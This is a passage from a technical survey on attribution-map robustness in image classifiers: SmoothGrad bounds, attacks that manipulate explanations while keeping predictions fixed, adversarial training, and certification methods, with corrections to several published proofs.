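Mohapatra and colleagues also prove that a Gaussian-smoothed classifier equals its Taylor series everywhere, so all of its derivatives at a single input together determine the whole function. If we knew them all exactly, we could compute the exact region in which the top class keeps more than half of the votes. But even the gradient, which is only the first derivative, takes many samples to estimate from votes.

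### How fast a SmoothGrad map can change

To limit changes in the explanation, we apply the slope argument to the gradient instead of the output. Suppose that $f$ is Lipschitz and its gradient is never longer than $B$. For any two directions $u$ and $v$ of length 1, $v\cdot\nabla f$ lies between $-B$ and $B$. Using it in place of $f$ in Stein's lemma gives

$$u^\top\nabla^2f_\sigma(x)\,v=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb E\big[Z\,v\cdot\nabla f(x+\epsilon)\big]\le\frac B\sigma\,\mathbb E|Z|=\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\frac B\sigma.$$

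The norm of the smoothed Hessian is thus at most about $0.80B/\sigma$, and the exact SmoothGrad map satisfies

$$\|\nabla f_\sigma(x+\delta)-\nabla f_\sigma(x)\|\le0.80\,\frac{B}{\sigma}\,\|\delta\|.$$

This bound does not depend on the number of features. The raw gradient of a ReLU network has no such bound, because it can jump when even a tiny step crosses a border between linear regions.

However, the guarantee is weak at the distances over which randomized smoothing certifies predictions. With vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the certified radius is $1.28\sigma$, and the bound allows the map to change by $1.02B$ over that distance. The map has norm at most $B$, and less if gradients at different noisy copies partly cancel. The bound therefore doesn't rule out a completely different map while the majority vote stays the same.

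We also need a value for $B$. Levine and colleagues point out that computing the Lipschitz constant of an unrestricted deep network is NP-hard and that known upper bounds are typically very large. For softmax probabilities, we can avoid the problem by applying Stein's lemma twice, which gives

$$u^\top\nabla^2f_\sigma(x)\,u=\frac1{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\big[(Z^2-1)f(x+\epsilon)\big].$$

If $f$ lies between 0 and 1, this is largest when $f=1$ wherever $|Z|>1$ and 0 elsewhere. The maximum is $2\phi(1)/\sigma^2\approx0.48/\sigma^2$, and the minimum is the negative of this. Therefore, for any network, the SmoothGrad map of a probability changes by at most $0.48/\sigma^2$ per unit of distance. This bound is tighter than the one with $B$ when $B$ exceeds about $0.61/\sigma$.

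These limits apply to the exact average over the noise. If the software reuses the same 50 noise vectors for every input, the map of a ReLU network still jumps whenever a noisy copy crosses a border, but each jump is a fiftieth of the jump in that copy's gradient. If it draws new noise each time, two maps of the same image differ by random error.

### A constant that is too small

In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues published a bound of the same form (their Theorem 2), but with a constant of $B/(2\sigma)$ instead of $0.80B/\sigma$. Their constant is too small, which we can check using a model with one input feature.

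Take $f(x)=|x|$, which a network with two ReLUs computes exactly, since $|x|=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$. Its slope is −1 or 1, so $B=1$. A noisy copy of $x$ is positive with probability $\Phi(x/\sigma)$, and the smoothed gradient is therefore

$$\Phi(x/\sigma)-\big(1-\Phi(x/\sigma)\big)=2\Phi(x/\sigma)-1.$$

At $x=0$, the smoothed gradient rises at a rate of $2\phi(0)/\sigma\approx0.80/\sigma$, which exceeds the bound of $0.5/\sigma$ in Theorem 2. For example, with $\sigma=1$, it rises from −0.080 at $x=-0.1$ to 0.080 at $x=0.1$. This change of 0.16 exceeds the theorem's limit of 0.10 over that distance. The same example works with any number of features if $f$ depends on only one of them.

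The error comes from Lemma 5 in the paper's appendix, which bounds the distance between the averages of two random vectors with densities $P$ and $Q$. If neither vector is ever longer than $B$, then the averages differ by at most

$$B\int|P(a)-Q(a)|\,da.$$

Agarwal and colleagues call this integral the total variation distance and use Pinsker's inequality to bound it by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. But that bound holds under the other common convention, which defines the total variation distance as half of the integral. Pinsker's inequality therefore bounds the full integral by $2\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so the proof is missing a factor of two.

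The KL divergence between Gaussian noise distributions centred on two inputs a distance $r$ apart is $r^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The lemma as written bounds the change by $Br/(2\sigma)$, but it is missing a factor of 2. The corrected bound, $Br/\sigma$, is about 25% larger than necessary. Stein's lemma reduces it to $0.80\,Br/\sigma$, and the example of $|x|$ confirms that this constant is the best possible.

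The corrected bound is about 60% larger than the published one. The paper's qualitative conclusion still holds because the bound remains independent of the number of features and inversely proportional to $\sigma$. For Lipschitz models, the corrected bound also applies to C-LIME as the number of samples goes to infinity.

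## How an attacker changes an explanation but not the prediction

A model can have the same output but completely different gradients at two nearly identical inputs. Take $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$, which a small ReLU network can compute as $x_2+\max(0,x_1-x_2)$. At $(1,0.999)$ the output is 1 and the gradient is $(1,0)$, so the first feature gets all the attribution. At $(0.999,1)$ the output is still 1, but the gradient is $(0,1)$.

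Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that an attacker can find such pairs deliberately in image classifiers. They describe a doctor who uses the attribution map of a pathology image to decide where to take a biopsy. If someone alters the image slightly, the diagnosis may stay correct while the map points to the wrong tissue. In their formulation, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

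$$\max_\delta\ D\big(I(x),I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and the same predicted class},$$

where $I$ is the attribution map, $D$ measures how much it changes, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The attacker knows the network's weights but leaves them alone, unlike in attacks that alter the model itself.

### Displacing the top-ranked pixels

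Ghorbani and colleagues first scaled each map so that its scores added up to 1, which prevents an attack from succeeding just by making every score larger or smaller. They then tested three attacks. The top-$K$ attack lowers the combined score of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels in the original map. The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and the targeted attack raises the scores in a region the attacker chooses. Each attack takes up to 300 small steps, and the attacker keeps the image from the step that changed the map most without changing the predicted class.

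They attacked 512 correctly classified ImageNet images on SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, and measured the overlap between the 1,000 highest-scored pixels before and after. As a control, they randomly moved every pixel value up or down by the full $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=8$, on a scale of 0 to 255, this random change alone reduced the average overlap to below 30% for all three attribution methods: raw gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. The top-K and mass-centre attacks reduced the overlap much further without significantly changing the model's confidence. Integrated Gradients was the hardest to attack.

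The random control makes the overlap figures harder to interpret. The top 1,000 pixels are only about 2% of the image, so two unrelated maps would share about 2% of them, well below 30%. But Ghorbani and colleagues report that random changes mostly rearranged local detail and left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. A low overlap can therefore mean that the speckle has moved while the map still highlights the same object. They found that the shift in the map's centre of mass matched the visible change best, and by this measure the mass-centre attack was the most effective. In one targeted example, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the map highlighted a cloud above it.

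They attribute the fragility to the network's local behaviour. The gradient map correctly measures the model's sensitivity at one input both before and after the attack, as in the example of $\max(x_1,x_2)$. But a user who takes the map as a general account of why the network recognised a truck will still be misled.

### Matching a chosen map

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, gave the attacker a more ambitious goal, which was to reproduce a particular map $h^t$ chosen in advance. They also wanted to preserve all the class outputs $g(x)$, not just the winning class. Their attack uses gradient descent to minimise

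$$\|h(x_{\text{adv}})-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x_{\text{adv}})-g(x)\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the attribution map and $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the altered image. The first term pulls the map towards the target, the second holds the outputs in place, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them.

For a gradient map, minimising the first term requires the Hessian, which is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. The map may jump at a border a tiny distance away, but gradient descent gets no indication of which way to go. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replaced each ReLU during the search with a softplus,

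$$\operatorname{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta z}),$$

whose slope rises gradually from 0 to 1. Ghorbani and colleagues had used the same substitution.

A smaller sharpness $\beta$ gives the search information about kinks that are further away, but makes the substitute less faithful to the real network. For example, at a distance of 0.1 from the kink, the second derivative of the softplus is about 2 for $\beta=10$ but only 0.005 for $\beta=100$. For most methods, Dombrowski and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 10 to 100 during the search, which improved the results slightly. They tested the altered images on the original ReLU network, so the success of the attack is not an artefact of the substitution.

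They ran the attack on 100 images for each of six attribution methods, using a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet. For each run they drew two images at random, computed the target map from one and altered the other. Three of the methods were raw gradients, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. The other three change how the backward pass works:

- Guided backpropagation discards negative components at each ReLU.
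- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the neurons of each layer in turn.
- Pattern attribution multiplies the weights by patterns learned from data.

The predicted class stayed the same in every run, and the median change in the output vector was on the order of $10^{-3}$. The altered images looked very similar to the originals, but their maps closely resembled the targets. Manipulating gradient maps gave comparable results on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, and the team also manipulated LRP maps on CIFAR-10.

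Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that an attacker can produce an arbitrary map. In the 100-image tests, though, every target was a map of another natural image. The best evidence for the wider claim is a single example whose target was a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated". The objective also has no term for the size of the perturbation. The team checked afterwards that the images looked alike, but the experiment doesn't show how closely an attacker could match a target within a fixed limit such as 8 brightness levels.

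The attack on LRP succeeds even though LRP is very stable under random noise. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020), the same group added Gaussian noise of 2.5% of the pixel range to CIFAR-10 images. The correlation between the maps with and without the noise was 0.32 for raw gradients, 0.53 for Integrated Gradients and 0.91 for LRP. An explanation that is stable under random noise may therefore still change under a deliberate attack.

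### Curvature of the constant-output surface

Dombrowski and colleagues explained why the attack works by considering the set of inputs with the same class score as $x$. With two features, this set is a contour line. With $d$ features, it is a surface of dimension $d-1$. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, just as the steepest way uphill is perpendicular to a contour line on a map. An attacker who keeps the score exactly constant has to stay on the surface, so the gradient's direction can change quickly only where the surface bends sharply.

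Suppose that $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1^2+x_2^2$, whose contours are circles. On a circle of radius $r$, a step of length $s$ along the contour turns the gradient by $s/r$ radians. With $r=0.1$, a step of 0.157 covers a quarter of the circle. If the step starts on the first axis, the gradient turns from that axis to the second, and all the attribution moves from one feature to the other. With $r=10$, the same step turns the gradient by less than one degree.

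The curvature of a circle is $1/r$. A surface in $d$ dimensions has $d-1$ principal curvatures at each point, which describe how fast the perpendicular turns as we move in $d-1$ different directions along the surface. For a unit vector $u$ along the surface, the curvature in that direction is

$$\frac{|u^\top\nabla^2f(x)\,u|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}.$$

It is large if the Hessian is large in that direction or the gradient is short.

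Theorem 1 of Dombrowski and colleagues concerns the normalised gradient $n(x)=\nabla f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|$ of a softplus network. Normalising leaves the relative scores of the features unchanged. For two inputs $p$ and $p_0$ on the same surface, the theorem states that

$$\|n(p)-n(p_0)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d_g(p,p_0)\le\beta C\,d_g(p,p_0).$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value on the piece of surface being considered. The geodesic distance $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path between the two inputs that stays on that surface, $\beta$ is the sharpness of the softplus, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the network. The normal turns by at most $|\lambda_{\max}|$ per unit of distance along the path, and adding up these turns proves the first inequality. On the circle with $r=0.1$, the bound for a quarter turn is $10\times0.157=1.57$, and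 the true change is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$.

The second inequality comes from a limit on the Hessian, whose size in a softplus network is at most proportional to $\beta$. The function $\max(x_1,x_2)$ shows this dependence. Its contours have a right-angled corner where $x_1=x_2$, and the gradient jumps there. Replacing the ReLU with a softplus rounds the corner, giving it a curvature of $\beta/\sqrt2$ at its sharpest point. The radius of curvature at that point is 0.14 for $\beta=10$ and 0.0014 for $\beta=1000$. As $\beta$ grows, the softplus approaches the ReLU and the bound grows without limit. β-smoothing, a defence that computes the explanation with a small $\beta$, also relies on this dependence.

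Ghorbani and colleagues had already linked fragile maps to the Hessian, since a small step $\delta$ changes the gradient by about $\nabla^2f(x)\,\delta$. But their example is not vulnerable in the sense they define. They take a model $S(x)=q(w\cdot x)$, where $q$ is a single nonlinear function, and show that the relative change in a feature's score can grow with the number of features. That change is the same for every feature because the gradient is always a multiple of $w$, so the map stays the same once we scale the scores to add up to 1. Geometrically, the model's surfaces of constant output are flat. A vulnerable model needs at least two directions that interact, as $\max(x_1,x_2)$ has.

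For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they also measured the angle between the direction that changes the map fastest and the direction that changes the score fastest, and they describe the two as orthogonal. Two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image are almost always within 3° of perpendicular, so we would expect this angle if the two were unrelated. It still gives an attacker plenty of room to change the map without changing the score much.

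### What the bound leaves open

Dombrowski and colleagues don't compute $C$ for any network. Their proof gives it as $\tilde C/c$, where $\tilde C$ is a sum of products of the layers' weight norms and $c$ is a lower limit on the gradient's length over the piece of surface. Each norm is the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights, which is large even for a layer that only copies its input. Copying 1,000 values gives a norm of about 32, so ten such layers multiply $\tilde C$ by at least $10^{15}$. Two vectors of length 1 can't differ by more than 2, so a bound above 2 contains no information. The 2020 paper replaces $\beta$ with $\beta/4$ in the limit on the Hessian, which is a tiny improvement on this scale.

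The constant $c$ also complicates the claim that a smaller $\beta$ provably makes explanations more robust, because $c$ is the minimum gradient length of the softplus network and so changes with $\beta$. If lowering $\beta$ makes the gradient much shorter somewhere on the surface, the bound may not fall.

Another difficulty is that the geodesic distance can be much longer than the straight-line distance. For example, a contour can be shaped like a hairpin, with two parallel sides 0.01 apart that meet in a tight bend 1 unit away. Two inputs on opposite sides are nearly identical, but the path between them along the contour is about 2 units long. The bend has a curvature of about 200, so the bound is about 400. The theorem also requires the piece of surface around the input to be connected, so we can't avoid the long path by using a small neighbourhood that contains both sides but not the bend.

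This limits what we can infer from a successful attack. If a small perturbation turns the gradient by a right angle, Theorem 1 implies that $|\lambda_{\max}|\,d_g$ is at least 1.41, but either high curvature or a long path could explain that. Dombrowski and colleagues attribute it to high curvature, which is plausible for networks with many kinks, but they measured neither quantity in their attacks.

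The 2020 paper avoids the problem by dropping the requirement to stay on the surface. If the Hessian's norm is never more than $H^*$, then the raw gradient changes by at most $H^*$ times the length of any path between the two inputs, including a straight line:

$$\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(x_{\text{adv}})\|\le H^*\,\|x-x_{\text{adv}}\|.$$

This version also covers real attacks, in which the output changes slightly. The bound on SmoothGrad maps has the same form, with $0.80B/\sigma$ in place of $H^*$. However, this bound limits changes in the gradient's length as well as its direction, and a change in length alone doesn't affect the ranking of the features.

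Neither bound limits the top-K overlap directly. The maps $(0.71,0.70)$ and $(0.70,0.71)$ differ by only 0.014, but their highest-scored features are different. In an image with 150,000 pixel values, many scores may be nearly tied, so a small rotation of the gradient could reorder many of them.

### Does adversarial training for classification help?

Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause mistakes, is a standard defence against attacks on predictions. In 2019, Levine and colleagues tested whether it also protects explanations. They trained two small convolutional networks on MNIST, one normally and one adversarially, attacked the raw gradient maps of both, and compared the highest-scored quarter of the pixels before and after the attack. The overlap was 57.3% for the ordinary network and 58.5% for the adversarially trained one. Unrelated maps would share 25%,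 so the attack had damaged both considerably, and adversarial training had barely helped.

Other experiments found a larger benefit. In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) attacked Integrated Gradients on four datasets with the method of Ghorbani and colleagues. In *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020) repeated the comparison with a larger network on two of those datasets, one of flower photographs and one of German traffic signs.

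| Experiment | Dataset | Overlap, ordinary training | Overlap, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | MNIST | 57.3% | 58.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | MNIST | 46.6% | 62.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 39.0% | 46.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | Traffic signs | 54.2% | 68.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | Flowers | 8.1% | 55.9% |
| Sarkar and colleagues, larger network | Traffic signs | 68.7% | 86.1% |
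| Sarkar and colleagues, larger network | Flowers | 38.2% | 80.8% |

The two MNIST results may differ partly because of the attribution method. Integrated Gradients multiplies each score by the pixel's value, which ties the map to the image. The attacks also differed. Levine and colleagues allowed a perturbation with a Euclidean length of ten standard deviations of pixel intensity. On MNIST, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, that length is about 3.1, the same as turning nine or ten black pixels white. This may have exceeded what their network had learned to resist. Chen and colleagues instead limited the change to each pixel and counted only the top 100 pixels. None of these experiments varied one factor at a time, so we can't tell which difference matters most.

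Chen and colleagues offer a reason why the protection is only partial. Integrated Gradients scores add up to the change in the function they explain, which here is the training loss. Chen and colleagues prove that adversarial training limits only the sum of these scores between the original and the altered input. If the attack raises one pixel's score by 5 and lowers another's by 5, the sum stays the same and training doesn't penalize the change. Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, similarly argue that adversarial training keeps the correct class's score high but doesn't explicitly limit the angle between the explanation maps of the two inputs. They accept that it helps somewhat because it smooths the decision surface, which agrees with the curvature account and with most of the results in the table.

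Training against attacks on the map itself gave more protection. Levine and colleagues used it to raise the overlap on MNIST to more than 80%, compared with 58.5% for the adversarially trained classifier under the same attack.

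## Certificates for attribution maps

Training a network to resist attacks on its attribution maps doesn't guarantee that a better attack will fail. A certificate provides a guarantee for every perturbation up to a stated size. In 2019, Levine and colleagues showed how to compute one for a smoothed attribution map, using the argument that certifies the predictions of randomized smoothing. Their method makes no assumptions about the network. An earlier method by Guang-He Lee and colleagues finds a radius within which the raw gradient is constant, but it works only for networks that are linear near the input.

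### Which features keep their rank

Suppose an attribution method gives every feature a score between 0 and 1. Let $h_i(x)$ be the score of feature $i$ and $\bar h_i(x)$ its average over Gaussian-noised copies of the input. Like an average class probability, $\bar h_i$ is the smoothed version of a function with values between 0 and 1. So $\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_i)$ changes by at most $\rho/\sigma$ when the input moves by a distance $\rho$, however the method computes its scores.

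As with the top class and its runner-up, one feature can lose $\rho/\sigma$ on this scale while another gains as much. Feature $i$ therefore stays level with feature $j$ or above it if

$$L(\bar h_i(x))\ge\bar h_j(x),\qquad L(z)=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(z)-2\rho/\sigma\big).$$

For example, $\sigma=0.15$ and $\rho=0.03$ give $2\rho/\sigma=0.4$. For a feature with a smoothed score of 0.80, $\Phi^{-1}(0.80)=0.84$. Subtracting 0.4 leaves 0.44, and $\Phi(0.44)=0.67$. No perturbation of length 0.03 or less can move this feature below one that scored 0.67 or lower before the perturbation.

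Levine and colleagues turned this rule into a lower bound on the top-K overlap. Suppose $K=10$ and we want to guarantee that at least eight of the top ten features stay there. If only seven stayed, three newcomers would have to enter, and the lowest-ranked of them would have started in 13th place or below. Three of the original ten would have dropped out, including at least one of the top eight, and this newcomer would have overtaken it. So it is enough to show that the feature in 8th place can't fall below the one in 13th. In general, we compare the $i$-th highest score with the $(2K-i+1)$-th, and the certificate is the largest $i$ for which the rule guarantees their order.

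Levine and colleagues compare the $i$-th score with the $(2K-i)$-th, which is valid but slightly stricter than necessary. Their rule can never certify all ten features, because it compares the 10th score with itself and requires a margin between them. The difference hardly matters for ImageNet images, where they set $K$ to about 30,000.

### Why plain SmoothGrad gets no useful certificate

In practice, we estimate the smoothed scores from $n$ noisy copies, and all $d$ estimates have to be accurate at once. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded values strays from its mean, shows that with 95% confidence no estimate is off by more than

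$$c=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2d/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

The estimate for feature $i$ may be too high and the one for feature $j$ too low, so the floor becomes $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(z-c)-2\rho/\sigma)-c$.

A 224 × 224 colour image has $d=150{,}528$ values. With the 50 copies typical of SmoothGrad, $c$ is 0.395, so two scores must differ by at least 0.79 on a scale of 0 to 1, even for a minute perturbation. With 8,192 copies, $c$ falls to 0.031. For $2\rho/\sigma=0.4$, the floors are:

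| Smoothed score | Exact average | 8,192 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.60 | below 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.29 | below 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | below 0 | below 0 |

Levine and colleagues tried this on two versions of SmoothGrad. In one, they took the absolute values of each copy's gradient, scaled them so that the largest was 1, and averaged the results. In the other, they squared the gradients instead of taking absolute values. With absolute values, the certificates were vacuous even with 8,192 copies. With squares, the best certificate was 0.00023 of $K$, or about seven pixel values out of 30,000.

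The table suggests a reason. If one entry of each map is far larger than the rest, scaling by that entry leaves most scores close to zero. With 8,192 copies, we can't certify that a score below about 0.10 is higher than even a score of zero.

### Sparsified SmoothGrad

Levine and colleagues solved the problem by discarding the sizes of the gradients. For each noisy copy of the input, they set the highest-scoring fraction $\tau$ of the entries to 1 and the rest to 0, then averaged the results. In this method, called Sparsified SmoothGrad, a feature's score is the share of noisy copies for which it ranks in the top $\tau$, much like a class's share of the votes in randomized smoothing. A feature that always ranks near the top gets a score close to 1, even if its gradient is much smaller than the largest one.

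Because each copy has exactly $\tau d$ ones, the averaged scores must add up to $\tau d$, which limits how many can be high. If $\tau=0.1$ and a feature ranks in the top tenth in at least half of the noisy copies, its score is at least 0.5. With 8,192 copies and $2\rho/\sigma=0.4$, its floor is at least 0.285. Fewer than $0.1d/0.285$ features can score higher than that, so the feature is certified to stay in the top 35%. With unlimited copies and a tiny perturbation, it is certified to stay in the top 20%.

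They computed certificates for 64 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50, with $K=0.2d$ and $\rho=0.03$, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Sparsified SmoothGrad's certificates were non-vacuous and considerably larger than those of the scaled version. But unrelated maps would share about 20% of their top fifth of pixels by chance, so a certified overlap below 20% doesn't rule out an unrelated map.

The perturbations are also extremely small. With a length of 0.03, an attacker can change one pixel value by about 8 of the 255 brightness levels, or 58 values by one level each. Ghorbani and colleagues changed every value by up to 8 levels in their attack, which can reach a length of about 12, or 400 times as long.

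Levine and colleagues tested the method against larger perturbations by attacking it on CIFAR-10. Because a gradient-based attack needs scores that vary smoothly, they used a relaxed version that sets the top 1% of entries to 1, the bottom 90% to 0, and scales the rest in between. This version was significantly more robust than ordinary SmoothGrad, and about as robust as averaging squared gradients, which had received almost no certificate on ImageNet. So a vacuous certificate doesn't mean that a map is easy to attack. However, they computed the perturbations on a separately trained network with smooth activations, and a direct attack might have done more damage.

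Results for the relaxed version also support the explanation for plain SmoothGrad's failure. On ImageNet, this version's certificates were almost as good as those of the fully sparsified map, but they were nearly vacuous again without the step that sets the top 1% to 1.

### What sparsifying gives up

Sparsified SmoothGrad applies a nonlinear operation to each gradient before averaging, so it is not the gradient of a smoothed model, and it can reverse the ranking of features. Suppose one feature has a slope of 100 at 10% of the noisy copies and 0 at the rest, while another has a slope of 1 everywhere. The gradient of the smoothed model is $(10,1)$. If we instead give the top feature at each copy a 1 and the other a 0, the average scores are 0.1 and 0.9.

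Scoring the top half of the features 1 and the rest 0 discards most of the information, even for a linear model. With weights of 10, 1, 0.9 and 0.1, the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The first two features tie although the first matters ten times as much, while the second and third get opposite scores although they matter almost equally. The map still has a perfect certificate, because the gradient is the same at every input.

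We could instead try to certify the gradient of the smoothed model. If the base model's gradient is never longer than $B$, a perturbation of length $\rho$ changes the exact SmoothGrad map by at most $0.80B\rho/\sigma$. The gap between the absolute values of two entries can then change by at most $\sqrt2$ times this amount. With $\rho/\sigma=0.2$, the bound guarantees that two features keep their order only if their absolute scores differ by at least $0.23B$. But the map has a length of at most $B$, so no more than 19 of the 150,528 entries can be that large. The bound can't guarantee the order of any two of the others, even if we know $B$ and have unlimited noisy copies.

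### Certifying individual pixels

A doctor who knows that the certified overlap is 60% still doesn't know which 60% of the highlighted pixels to trust. In 2025, Anani and colleagues addressed this by treating attribution as segmentation, the task of assigning a class to each pixel. They use two classes, "in the top K% of scores" and "not in the top K%", so $K$ is a percentage here rather than a number of features. They compute a map for each noisy copy of the input, label every pixel in each map, and count each pixel's labels across the copies. They then compare the share of the most common label with a threshold $\tau$, which is different from the fraction that Levine and colleagues keep. If the share is above $\tau$, they certify the pixel with that label, and otherwise they abstain.

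The majority label can change only if its share falls to one half, which takes a perturbation of length at least

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

With $\sigma=0.15$ and $\tau=0.75$, the radius is $0.15\times0.674=0.10$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker can change one value by 25 brightness levels, or 650 values by one level each, and stay within this radius.

Anani and colleagues state that the certified label stays the same throughout the radius, which is slightly too strong. A pixel with a share of 0.76 may drop to 0.74 after a small step, and the method would then abstain. The majority label, however, can't change within the radius. The certificate also doesn't apply to the map a user gets by running the attribution method once on the original image.

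The method works with any attribution method, because it uses only the finished maps. The team tested twelve on 100 ImageNet images, using four convolutional networks and a vision transformer, with 100 noisy copies per image. They chose images that two of the networks had classified with high confidence, so the results may not carry over to ambiguous ones. The twelve methods belong to three families:

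- Backpropagation methods: raw gradients, guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, Input × Gradient and LRP.
- Activation methods, which combine a network's internal feature maps into a coarse heatmap: CAM, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Layer-CAM.
- Perturbation methods: occlusion and RISE, which covers the image with thousands of random masks and weights each mask by the resulting output.

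They computed maps at the input and at the network's last spatial layer, which has a much coarser grid, and enlarged the coarser maps to the size of the image.

For maps computed at the input, every backpropagation method except LRP had almost no certified pixels on ResNet-18 at larger radii. RISE had the most, followed by LRP. RISE probably benefits from its coarse masks, which start as a 6 × 6 grid and so give neighbouring pixels similar scores. LRP's result is consistent with its stability under random noise in the 2020 experiment by Dombrowski and colleagues. The attacks that manipulated LRP targeted single maps, whereas the certificate covers a majority vote over the maps of noisy copies of the input.

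The amount of computation depends on the attribution method. Certifying a gradient map takes 100 backward passes. Anani and colleagues used 6,000 masks for each RISE map, so certifying one takes 600,000 evaluations of the network.

A larger radius requires more noise, a higher threshold or both. When the team raised the noise to reach a radius of 0.22, most methods certified fewer pixels. When they raised the threshold to 0.95 with 100 copies, no method certified anything. Even a unanimous result couldn't establish a share above 0.95, because a pixel whose true share is exactly 0.95 has a 0.6% chance of getting the same label in all 100 copies, and the allowed error was 0.1%.

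### Stable but uninformative maps

A method that ignores the model and always highlights the centre of the image would have every pixel certified at any radius. Anani and colleagues found a similar result at the last layer of the convolutional networks, where raw gradients and guided backpropagation had the highest certification rates but produced nearly constant, grid-like maps. They attribute these patterns to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block.

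They detected the problem with a localisation test. They joined four images of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid, explained one of the classes, and measured what fraction of the pixels certified as important lay in that class's quarter. Raw gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than chance at the last layer. LRP, RISE and occlusion reached nearly perfect scores at the input when only the top 10% of pixels were certified.

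The localisation score ignores how many pixels a method certifies. A method that certified only ten pixels as important in the whole grid, all in the correct quarter, would get a perfect score. This matters for raw gradients at the input, which localised better than the other backpropagation methods on ResNet-18 but certified almost no pixels.

The overall certification rate can also mislead because it counts pixels certified as unimportant. With $K=10$, an attribution method that returns fresh random scores every time would place each pixel outside the top 10% on about 90% of the noisy copies. That exceeds the threshold of 0.75, so with enough copies we would certify every pixel as unimportant and report a rate of 100%. With $K=50$, the same method would get 0%. For small $K$, only the pixels certified as important are very informative.

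In a third test, the team deleted the certified pixels, starting with the most important, and recorded how far the network's confidence fell. At the input, confidence fell most steeply for LRP and RISE. At the last layer, the first deletion changed the prediction for most methods, including the two that localised no better than chance. Anani and colleagues suspect that deleting pixels in a grid-like pattern disrupts the prediction regardless of where the relevant object is. A large drop in confidence is therefore weak evidence that the deleted pixels mattered.

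They conclude that LRP and RISE offer the best balance across the three tests. RISE also did best on the vision transformer, for which they had no version of LRP or CAM. Activation methods did well at the last layer of the convolutional networks but certified poorly on the transformer.

### Certificates from Rényi divergence

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, certify the top-K overlap differently. For each noisy copy of the input, they replace every score with a fixed weight that depends only on the score's rank. The weights decrease gradually with rank, unlike the ones and zeros of Sparsified SmoothGrad. They also add up to 1, so we can read the averaged map as a probability distribution over the features.

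Rényi divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and its order $\alpha$ controls the emphasis on large differences. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ centred on two inputs a distance $\rho$ apart, it equals $\alpha\rho^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Processing the noisy inputs cannot increase this divergence, so it also limits the difference between the two averaged maps. Liu and colleagues calculate the smallest divergence that could remove a given number of features from the top $K$. If $\alpha\rho^2/(2\sigma^2)$ is below that threshold, fewer than that number of features can leave the top $K$.

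This guarantee holds for perturbations of limited Euclidean length, but it isn't always stronger than the earlier one. For two features with averaged scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the best choice of $\alpha$ certifies their order up to $0.67\sigma$, while the rule of Levine and colleagues certifies it up to $0.84\sigma$.

Liu and colleagues also claim guarantees against attackers who can change every pixel value by up to a fixed amount, using noise with thinner tails than a Gaussian. These guarantees are wrong because the proof uses the divergence for a shift in a single pixel value as if it applied to the whole image. The divergences of independent pixels add up, so shifting all of them produces a far larger total.

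A simple example shows that the guarantee can fail. Suppose an attribution method highlights the left half of an image if the total brightness is above a threshold and the right half otherwise. On a 224 × 224 colour image, independent noise with standard deviation 0.1 typically changes the total by about 39, while an attack that lowers every pixel value by 0.02 reduces it by about 3,000. If the total starts 1,500 above the threshold, practically every noisy copy highlights the left half before the attack and the right half after it. The regions highlighted before and after the attack then have no overlap, although Liu and colleagues report a guaranteed overlap of 67% for attacks of this size.

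The experiments used perturbations made by attacking the raw gradient and measured how much the smoothed maps changed. An attack of size 0.02 left an overlap of 67.4%, close to the supposed guarantee. This doesn't confirm the bound, because an attack on the smoothed map itself might have reduced the overlap further. The experiments do show a practical computational advantage over Sparsified SmoothGrad. The method preserved about 10% more of the top features with 50 noisy copies, and more than twice as many with only five.

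### Certificates from uniform noise

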